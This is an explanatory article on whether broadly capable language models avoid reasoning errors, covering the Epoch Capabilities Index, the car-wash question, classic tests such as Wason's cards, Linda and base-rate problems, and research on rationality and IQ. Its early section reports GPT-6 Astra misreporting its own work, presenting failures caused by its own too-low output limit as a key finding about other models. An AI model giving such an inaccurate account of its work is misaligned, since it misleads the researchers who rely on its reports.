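# Does broad AI capability imply rationality? How reasoning errors in language models are measured

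## What does it mean to ask whether a capable model is rational?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is likely to come next. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Some researchers measure these models' capability, meaning how well they perform across many kinds of task. Others use methods from psychology, logic and economics to look for reasoning errors, which are answers that break a stated standard of rationality, such as the rules of logic or the axioms of probability. Whether a sufficiently capable model makes no such errors, or at least none that recur, is an empirical question, and much of the difficulty in answering it is defining it precisely.

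In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians confirmed that the version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, compiles. Nine months earlier, in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model never gave the right answer in twenty attempts, which is to drive, because the car has to be there.

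That comparison is a little unfair, because Sonnet 4.5 is an older and weaker model than the one behind the proof. GPT-6 Astra is a cleaner case. It scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the same model ordinary research work, including a pilot experiment on other language models. Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The failures came from Astra's own setting, so they were not evidence about the tested models' abilities, and recognizing this takes far less mathematics than FrontierMath does.

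### How developers train a model, and why its answers vary

Training starts with prediction. Developers collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to whichever token really comes next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity they try to make small is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

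This sum has no term for whether the text is true. A page of fallacies counts as much as a page of proofs, and an ideal predictor continues each in the same style. Still, the most efficient way to predict the last line of a correct calculation may be to do the calculation, so a model can develop some ability to reason from learning prediction alone.

Later stages change what training rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem, a program tests the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use this second method to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps matter because the model can use results it has already written in later steps.

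A trained language model answers a question by computing a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so one early draw can change the whole answer. Software can also take the most likely token every time, which removes most of the variation. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) skips the drawing and reads the probabilities directly, scoring the car wash question as $s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$. Six of its seven models gave "walk" the higher probability, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 means odds of nine to one, so about one draw in ten would still produce "drive", compared with about one in a million at 13.8. Someone who asked only once would probably get "walk" in both cases and could not tell how much the probabilities differed.

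### Capability as a single number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark loses its use once the best models approach full marks, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by merging benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now draws on 41 of them, by Epoch AI's current description. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and a logistic curve links them:

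$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using the models that different benchmarks have in common. Good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's estimated capability the most.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimated at launch that every five points roughly doubled the length of software task a model could complete. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists 173 as the best score among 248 tracked models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places. If the doubling rule still held, the 23 points since GPT-5 would mean tasks more than twenty times as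 long. Small gaps mean little, though, because every refit with new data shifts the old scores slightly. For this reason, Claude Opus 4.5 has 152 on its Epoch AI page and just under 150 in another of Epoch AI's tables.

A single number only makes sense if scores on different benchmarks are correlated, and to a surprising degree they are. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor behind all of them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found the same strong pattern of positive correlations among 39 language models' scores on 14 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on a math benchmark predicts its rank on a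 coding benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. That sum captures about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions about everyday situations, has a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 of a graduate-level science test. So in this data, models that know more science also tend to be harder to trick. This is evidence for a link between capability and good reasoning, but two things weaken it somewhat. The sum doesn't explain the other half of the variance, and Epoch AI warns that almost any two tests will correlate when a benchmark's results span several years, because old models do worse than new ones at nearly everything.

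Epoch's analysis describes two possible explanations for why the scores rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and the scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The second component of the data slightly supports the contingent explanation. It picks out Claude models, which did well at operating computers and less well at vision and advanced mathematics, in line with what Anthropic had chosen to work on. If the deep explanation is right, resistance to reasoning errors should improve without anybody aiming at it, whereas under the contingent explanation it improves only where developers train for it.

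The index was not meant to measure everything, and several of its omissions matter for rationality. Its overall score hides differences between a model's abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. The index also checks each answer separately against a key, so it cannot detect contradictions between answers. Finally, it reflects something close to a model's best performance. Epoch's table gives Claude Opus 4.6 the same score of 155.6 whether the model writes no reasoning or up to 120,000 tokens of it, although the model may reason much less well for a user who gets the quick version.

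Developers can also train towards the benchmarks, which inflates the score. Outside the benchmarks, Hong found that none of six models, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The distances on the scale also depend on the statistical model behind it, much as they do for IQ, an objection that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises. It is safer to use the index to rank models than to treat ten points as a fixed amount of intelligence.

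### Missing knowledge, systematic error and random error

A model that names the wrong capital for a country lacks a fact. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) would count this as a reasoning failure, because its definition includes factual correctness along with logical coherence and relevance. That definition is too broad for judging rationality, since a perfectly rational agent can be ignorant as long as it doesn't draw bad conclusions from the information it has. A fair test therefore supplies every fact the answer needs, or checks separately that the model knows them. The car wash question is fair in this sense, as it is hard to believe that Sonnet 4.5 did not know that washing a car requires the car.

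Some reasoning errors are systematic, meaning that the model makes the same mistake each time it is asked the question. Others are random and vary between attempts. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the same question ten times, and GPT-5 answered correctly seven times. At that rate, GPT-5 would pass a single trial with probability 0.7, but would pass a test requiring ten correct answers in a row with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Neither a pass nor a fail describes the model well, and a report that a model "fails" a problem is hard to interpret without the number of trials.

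The two sorts of error also respond differently to repetition, because taking the majority answer reduces the effect of noise but strengthens the effect of a bias. If a model is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer out of eleven is right about 92% of the time. If something in the question biases the model so that it is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer is right about 8% of the time.

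Repeating a question is not enough to show that an error is systematic in the sense that matters for rationality, because a model may give the same wrong answer to one wording a hundred times and get the next wording right. Song and colleagues classify this kind of instability, where small changes to a question make a model fail where it had seemed adequate, separately from plain inability. To show a cognitive bias, a researcher also has to vary the wording and find that answers keep shifting the same way in response to something that should make no difference.

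### Three readings of "implies"

The strongest reading is that above some level of capability, a model makes no systematic reasoning errors. One model above that level with one stable error would refute this. The claim needs to give the level as a number, because otherwise a defender can dismiss every counterexample by saying that the model was not capable enough. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an index score of about 147, and all twenty of its answers were wrong. That is strong evidence against the claim if the level is set at 147, but irrelevant if it is set at 173.

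A weaker reading is that rationality tends to rise with capability. One blunder by a leading model would not refute this, but a comparison of many models would if the rate of reasoning errors stayed level or grew as the index rose. The comparison needs models of similar age, for the reason already given about tests that span years, and questions that are not part of the index. SimpleBench is one of the benchmarks in Epoch's data, so a correlation between it and the index is partly a correlation of the index with itself. The weaker reading can be true even if capability does not guarantee rationality. A reply to *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a graph in which irrational failures decline as capacity grows, but nothing ensures that they reach zero.

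The remaining interpretation is that a capable model has the capacity to reason correctly about a problem but lacks a reliable habit of doing so unprompted. This would be wrong if the model still failed when given the most helpful instructions anyone could devise, short of the answer, because it would then lack the capacity. It would also be wrong if the model reliably succeeded without help, because it would then have the habit too.

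Jo's experiment supports this reading for at least one model. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 85% correct when it was told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding. Details about the car and where it was parked raised its accuracy only to 30%. The instructions arguably did part of the reasoning, because stating the task is the step the model had left out, but the model still had to supply the fact that the car must be at the car wash to be washed. The benefit of the instructions was also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the later Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the short instructions alone, but only 0 to 30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt like those used in commercial products.

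If models can reason well but don't do so by default, capability may still correlate with rationality, since better models may need less prompting, but it doesn't guarantee it. This may also explain why capability scores and reasoning tests can give different results for the same model. A score obtained with a model's best settings mostly measures what it can do, while a plain question from a user tests what it does by default.

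### Why expectations differ

People who expect capability to bring rationality can point to the general factor and argue that if one ability underlies so many tasks, logic and probability should depend on it too. They can also argue from competitive pressure that training for success ought to remove circular preferences, since an agent that has them will accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer.

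Those who doubt that capable models are rational point to how the models are trained. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* accepts that language models can be rational but calls this incidental, because they learn to emulate human writing by predicting it and may at any moment emulate something less sensible. Song and colleagues add that models inherit cognitive biases from human text, and that feedback from biased human raters can make these biases worse.

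The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, when imitation made up nearly all of training, and it notes in a footnote that later stages might change its conclusion. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers. The argument from imitation has therefore lost more force in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, than in everyday advice and open-ended judgement, where no program can. Hong and colleagues found a similar difference, with models better at clearly defined work than at tasks that call for judgement.

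Part of the disagreement is about what "rationality" means. One commenter on the essay defined it as the quality of the mental procedures that solve problems. By that definition, a model that solves more problems is more rational, and no experiment could show otherwise. Testing whether capability implies rationality requires a standard of rationality that is independent of capability scores.

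## By what standard is an answer irrational?

Psychologists and economists had such standards long before language models existed. The main ones are deductive logic, the axioms of probability, Bayes' rule and expected utility. Each has a classic test question that most people get wrong, and researchers now put these questions to models too. For several of them, though, experts still disagree about whether the popular answer is a mistake.

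### Deductive logic and the four cards

A deductive argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. In the 1960s, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous test of deductive reasoning. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and an experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that someone must turn over to check the claim.

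The correct answer is to turn over the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and either card could reveal that pair. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule also allows a consonant to be paired with an even number. Of the first 128 students Wason tested, only five got this right. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, 46% chose the A and the 4, and 33% chose the A alone.

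People who turn the 4 seem to assume that the rule also works backwards, from even numbers to vowels. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* recounts that very few people gave a completely correct answer even after Wason warned them against this with examples and explanations. Changing the subject matter helps much more. *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans* (Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which roller coaster riders must be at least five feet tall. Most people see at once that they should check the person who is allowed to ride and the person who is only four feet tall, although the logic is the same as with the letters and numbers.

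### Probability and Linda

The axioms of probability imply that a combination of two things can't be more probable than either of them alone. If $T$ means "Linda is a bank teller" and $F$ means "Linda is active in the feminist movement", then

$$P(T) = P(T \text{ and } F) + P(T \text{ and not } F) \ge P(T \text{ and } F).$$

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and they explained it by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so adding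 feminism makes the description fit her better, even though it also makes it less probable.

The probability that Linda is a bank teller has no known correct value. People with different information may reasonably give different estimates, and the axioms of probability only restrict how one person's estimates relate to each other. The experiment can therefore show that two of a person's estimates are inconsistent, but not that any single estimate is wrong.

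### Bayes' rule and the positive test

Bayes' rule tells someone how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease, that a test detects 90% of the people who have it, and that the test also gives a false positive for 9% of the people who don't. A randomly chosen person tests positive. The probability that this person is ill is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} \approx 0.09.$$

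In a group of 10,000 people, for example, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 891 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. So 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%. An answer near 90% confuses the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill.

Kahneman and Tversky tested the same mistake with taxis. In their problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that a Blue cab caused an accident. The calculated probability that the cab was Blue is 0.41. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports that the most common answer among several hundred people was 0.8, the reliability of the witness. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect because people ignore the base rate, which here is the share of cabs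 that are Blue.

### Expected utility and a pair of identical gambles

Choices need a different standard, since two people can agree about every probability and still want different things. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that make a person's choices fit together. The person must be able to compare any two options, and must not prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. No option may be infinitely better than another. And someone who prefers P to Q must still prefer P when both come with the same chance of getting something else instead, a condition called independence. Anyone whose preferences meet all of this chooses as if maximising

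$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u$ measures how much the person values it.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a violation with two questions that Kahneman and Tversky asked in 1979. In each question, the person first receives some money and then chooses between two options.

| Money in advance | Option | Final amount |
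|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A: 50% chance of winning 1,000 | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely |
| 1,000 | B: win 500 for certain | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | C: 50% chance of losing 1,000 | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely |
| 2,000 | D: lose 500 for certain | 1,500 |

Most people take the certain 500 in the first question and gamble in the second. But A and C lead to the same final amounts, and so do B and D. The only difference is that one question describes the outcomes as gains and the other as losses.

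No utility function over final amounts is consistent with strictly preferring the certain option in one question and the gamble in the other. Either choice can be rational if it is the same in both questions. Someone who values money by its square root gets $\sqrt{1500} \approx 38.7$ from the certain option and an average of about 38.2 from the gamble, so they should take the certain option both times. Someone who enjoys risk may gamble both times.

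Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed from results like these, holds that people value gains and losses rather than final amounts, and it describes them well. A defender could argue that winning 500 and losing 500 are therefore different outcomes. This defence is weak because whoever writes the question can then decide which of two identical bets the person takes.

### Belief and choice

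These examples reflect a distinction that Bini and colleagues make between rational beliefs, which follow Bayes' rule, and rational preferences, which follow expected utility. A belief task such as the medical test has one correct answer, given the information in the question. But no single choice in the table above is wrong, so a researcher needs at least two answers from the same person or model to find a mistake in preferences.

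Irrational beliefs and irrational choices can be hard to separate in practice. When Tversky and Kahneman turned the Linda problem into a choice by asking students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still bet on the feminist bank teller, a bad choice caused by a bad belief. Choices alone may also not show whether the belief is at fault. People often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations. They may misjudge the probabilities, or they may know them and prefer to give unlikely outcomes extra weight.

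### Consistency and accuracy

Suppose that 5 out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and that 4 of those 5 are feminists. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 50% chance that she is a feminist bank teller obeys the conjunction rule, but is off by 55 and 46 percentage points. Another forecaster, who answers 4% and 5%, breaks the rule but is off by only one point each time. Completely accurate answers can't contradict each other, so inconsistent answers must contain an error, but inconsistency is a poor guide to the size of that error.

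Agreement between answers proves even less, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the car wash question.

Accuracy also has problems as a standard. Fewer than 3% of credit card transactions are fraudulent, so a program that labels every transaction as legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but catches no fraud. A count of correct answers means little until someone decides which mistakes matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on bounded rationality has found that meeting a standard of consistency can interfere with accuracy, and vice versa.

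### When the "error" may be a sensible answer

*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that many people in the Linda experiment did not take the question to be about mathematical probability. In conversation, listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. The conjunction rule holds whatever Linda is like, so her description would be irrelevant to a mathematical question. A listener who assumes that the description matters may therefore decide that "probable" means something like "plausible", and "Linda is a feminist bank teller" could well be the more plausible story.

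To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students, then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imagined participant who was not a native speaker. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Fifteen students had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical explanation. The study was small, and because the students explained the word after answering, some may have chosen a meaning that suited their answer.

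A better test removes the ambiguous word by asking how many out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and feminists. In one experiment, asking about frequency instead of probability cut the share of participants who violated the conjunction rule from 77% to 27%. Something about the original wording clearly affects the answers, although many participants still violated the rule.

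Tversky and Kahneman had already considered that students might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. They changed the option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also devised a bet that avoids the word "probable". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and a player wins $25 if a chosen sequence turns up during 20 rolls. Among students who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't appear without it. The conversational explanation probably accounts for part of the Linda result, but it is hard to see how it could explain this one.

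The correct answer to a Bayes problem depends on assumptions that the question may not state. The 9% in the medical example holds only if the person comes from the general population. If a doctor orders the test because of symptoms, the chance of disease before the test might be 20%, and a positive result would raise it to 71%. The cab problem gives the share of Blue cabs in the city, which may differ from their share of night-time accidents. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi thought the fallacy in this problem would be to use the base rate. Gigerenzer has been a leading participant in this dispute since 1990. In a related task, he found that base-rate neglect largely disappeared once participants drew the cases from a real urn and could see that the sampling was random.

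Even Wason's answer depends on how the rule is read. The standard solution treats the rule as a material conditional, a statement that is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, and applies it only to the four cards. *From is to ought, and back* describes an alternative by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who read the rule as a claim about how probable an even number is, given a vowel. On their reading, the four cards are evidence about a general pattern. If vowels and even numbers are both rare, almost every odd number has a consonant behind it whether or not the rule holds, so turning the 7 reveals very little, and turning the 4 can be more useful. This is a decent defence of choosing the 4 over the 7 when the rule is about cards in general, but not when people have clearly been told that it covers only the four on the table.

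Wording can carry information too. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% of participants chose to save 200 for certain, but when another version described the same programmes by the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble. Gigerenzer cites research suggesting that people convey unspoken messages through their choice of words, and that listeners are right to notice. For example, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive may be recommending the operation, while one who says that 10% die may be advising against it. The gambles in which people receive 1,000 or 2,000 in advance are a cleaner test, because the questions state every amount and nobody is giving advice.

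### Allais, Ellsberg and disagreement about the rules

The critics discussed so far mostly accepted the rules but questioned whether the experiments tested them fairly. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg questioned expected utility itself.

Allais asked people to choose between a certain million and a lottery that offers a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then offered them an 11% chance of 1 million or a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people take the certain million, then go for the 5 million. Under expected utility, with amounts in millions, taking the certain million means that

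$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and going for the 5 million in the other question means exactly the opposite. These choices break the independence condition, because the two questions differ only in an 89% chance that pays the same whichever option the person takes.

Still, the choices are easy to defend. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing will regret it much more than someone who loses a long shot. Economists have built formal theories around regret and the special weight people give to certainty that drop the independence axiom. One could also keep expected utility theory by counting regret as part of the outcome, but if any feeling can change an outcome's utility, almost no choice will violate the theory.

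In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are choosing the more probable colours, they must think that red is more likely than black in the first case and less likely in the second. They could reply that they have no probability for black at all and would rather bet on odds they know. Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms for this kind of case, found that his own intuitions violated them. He thought the theory applied only to what he called small worlds, in which a person knows every possible outcome in advance, and Gigerenzer notes that he considered it "ridiculous" to apply it more widely.

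One way to separate these cases from ordinary mistakes is to explain the rule to people and see whether they still defend their answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians a medical version of the Linda problem, and on average 91% broke the conjunction rule. When 24 other physicians discussed their answers to it, none defended them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Ellsberg and Allais, by contrast, knew which axioms were in question and thought the axioms were wrong.

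### Rationality with limited time

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected that the classical standards ignore the time and effort thinking takes. Finding the best move in chess by brute calculation would mean checking more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so a player who settles for a good move is hardly irrational. Simon called this satisficing, which means looking through the options only until one is good enough. Savage saw the same difficulty in his own theory. To obey it fully, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

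Resource rationality turns this objection into a standard by judging a method on its expected reward minus a penalty for the time and computation it uses. For example, a quick method might be right 90% of the time with no penalty, and a slow one right 99% of the time with a penalty of 2. For a prize of 10, the quick method is worth 9 and the slow one 7.9. For a prize of 100, they are worth 90 and 97, so the slow method is better. A quick answer that is reasonable in a casual conversation can therefore be irrational in a hospital, where more is at stake.

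Gigerenzer's version, ecological rationality, judges a method by how well it works in a particular environment. One simple method, tallying, counts the reasons for and against an option without weighing them. When there are few past cases to learn from, tallying often predicts new cases better than linear regression, which calculates the best weight for each reason. With so little data, the calculated weights partly reflect chance patterns that won't happen again. Gigerenzer and two colleagues also searched more than 100 studies of circular preferences and found no evidence that these had cost anyone money.

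These views are less radical than they can seem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* separates theories that change the standard of rationality from theories that keep it and say people fail to meet it, and puts Simon and Gigerenzer in the first group. But in his early work, Simon kept expected utility as the ideal and denied only that anyone could reach it. Some of Gigerenzer's rules of thumb also depend on consistency. One is to check the most reliable clue first, then the next most reliable, which is impossible if the ranking of clues is circular.

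Limited time also excuses only some mistakes. A model can reasonably give a rough answer to a hard scheduling problem when the user wants a quick reply. But limited time doesn't justify telling someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash, because it takes only one short sentence to reason that the car has to be there.

### What a model's rationality score means

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark meant to measure rationality as a whole. A model fills in questionnaires about emotion regulation and self-reflection, solves logic problems, reports its attitude to risk and plays games against copies of itself. A dislike of risk isn't an error, though, as the square-root example showed. The benchmark counts betrayal as rational in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player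 gains by betraying the other, but counts cooperation as rational in its group games. Each scoring rule makes some sense for its own game, since cooperation can benefit players who will meet again. But when Zhou and colleagues report that models show high rationality overall, it isn't clear what a model with a higher score would do better.

The labels given to tests can also mislead. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* uses Wason's cards to measure confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a belief. Other researchers use them to measure logical reasoning, so the same wrong choice of card can be reported as either a bias or a failure of logic. Zhou and colleagues also classify the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect under practical rationality, which concerns decisions, although they are errors of belief by the definitions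 of Bini and colleagues. Anyone combining results from several papers therefore has to check the test questions themselves.

Bini and colleagues sort each answer as rational, human-like but irrational, or neither. Whether the human-like answers are a fault depends on the model's purpose. Economists have begun to use models in place of human participants, and a model that takes the certain 500 and then gambles to avoid the loss suits that use. Karanjai and colleagues also suggest that building human biases into AI could make it represent human decisions more accurately. A model that manages someone's savings should not make that pair of choices, because its decisions would then depend on whether a report mentioned gains or losses. It should still match how much risk the client is willing to take.

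## Are more intelligent people more rational?

Most people get Wason's cards and the Linda problem wrong. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have long argued that those who get them right are not simply the most intelligent people. If they were, an IQ test would already measure rationality and a separate test would be unnecessary. Other intelligence researchers dispute this view, and their disagreement closely resembles the question of whether broadly capable language models are rational, with IQ in place of the capability index.

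### Ability, disposition and learned rules

*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) argues that IQ tests leave out part of thinking itself, which is a more radical criticism than the usual one that they ignore qualities such as empathy or motivation. No common IQ test measures whether people neglect base rates, or whether they choose differently when a question mentions losses instead of gains.

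That alone proves little, because a test can predict things it doesn't contain. A vocabulary test has no sums in it, yet people with large vocabularies tend to be better at sums. The relevant measure is the correlation between the scores, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and a range of tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. If both scores follow a bell curve, 56 to 61% of the people in the top half for intelligence are also in the top half for the reasoning task, compared with 50% by chance.

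Stanovich's explanation is that good reasoning takes a disposition to stop and check as well as ability. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, including many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, who could do the arithmetic. The psychologist Jonathan Evans described this as the difference between "what people are able to do and what they are inclined to do". *Intelligence and Rationality*, a 2019 handbook chapter, builds this distinction into a theory of the mind in which reasoning well requires both the ability to override a quick answer and the tendency to do so.

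People also need learned rules, which Stanovich calls mindware. For example, someone who never learned to count the healthy people who test positive may think hard about the medical test problem and still get it wrong. Some learned ideas make reasoning worse, and Stanovich and West give astrology as an example.

IQ tests mostly measure ability. Their questions rarely have a tempting wrong answer, so they give little information about who would stop to check one. To measure what IQ tests miss, Stanovich, West and their colleague Maggie Toplak devised the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, describes a design with 20 subtests, covering areas including probability, scientific reasoning, resistance to tempting answers and belief in harmful ideas. *Associations among the Subtests* reports results for 372 people and says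 a short version with 11 subtests takes most people less than two hours. Stanovich told Hale (2016) that the CART was a "demonstration of concept" and would need more work to become a standardised test.

### A correlation of 0.54

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 adults ten tests of mental ability and four of rationality: Wason's cards, a set of questions like the Linda problem, and two kinds of base-rate question. Correlations between individual tests of rationality and reasoning ability ranged from 0.07 to 0.40, excluding one base-rate test that gave strange results. The latent correlation between rationality and general intelligence was higher, at 0.54.

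A latent correlation estimates how closely two abilities would be related if the tests measured them without error. A test score depends partly on luck, such as a good guess or a moment's distraction, and luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another. It therefore makes the observed correlation smaller than the real one. The simplest correction is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}},$$

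where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error. In this study, a well-known test of pattern puzzles had a reliability of 0.81, but one set of base-rate questions had only 0.46. The observed correlation between them was 0.33, and $0.33 / \sqrt{0.81 \times 0.46}$ is about 0.54.

Burgoyne and colleagues used a more elaborate method, which requires several tests of rationality and several of ability. They assumed that one unobserved factor affects scores on all the rationality tests and another affects scores on all the ability tests, and estimated the correlation between the two factors. Luck on one test, or a skill that only one test requires, doesn't affect scores on the others, so it doesn't count towards either factor.

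With a latent correlation of 0.54, about 68% of the people in the top half for intelligence would also be in the top half for rationality. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but when the researchers forced the correlation to be 1, their model fitted the data much worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after they accounted for general intelligence, though the researchers concede that some of this could come from the similar format of the questions.

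The evidence for a rationality factor is somewhat weak. The factor explains 74% of the variation on the Linda-type questions but only 11% on Wason's cards, so it mostly reflects reasoning about probability. The cards were also too hard to separate people well, with an average score of 0.74 out of 10. On one base-rate test, people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. Burgoyne and colleagues dropped this test from the analysis, which is defensible because some of its questions were confusing or left out the false-positive rate. But they acknowledge that the result could also be evidence that there is no general ability to be rational.

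Even the base-rate test they kept had questionable answers. One question describes Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he is more likely to live in a condo or a farmhouse. Farmhouse residents outnumber condo residents by about 332 to 1 in the sample, so the official answer is the farmhouse. But if the description fits condo residents 300 times as often as farmhouse residents, the odds are almost even and the condo is a sensible answer too. A test that marks sensible answers wrong will understate how rational its best participants are, and may also understate the correlation between rationality and intelligence.

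The study also points to attention control as a possible reason why intelligence helps. Four of the ability tests measured it, for example by asking people to resist the reflex to look at a flashing asterisk and look away instead. Attention control fully accounted for the link between rationality and working memory, and partly for the link between rationality and the ability to solve new problems. This makes sense if the hard part of a trick question is holding back the first answer that comes to mind.

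### The case that rationality is just intelligence

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes his analysis of data on 1,570 people from a study of twins in Brisbane. The participants had taken tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern recognition, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick questions that includes the bat-and-ball problem.

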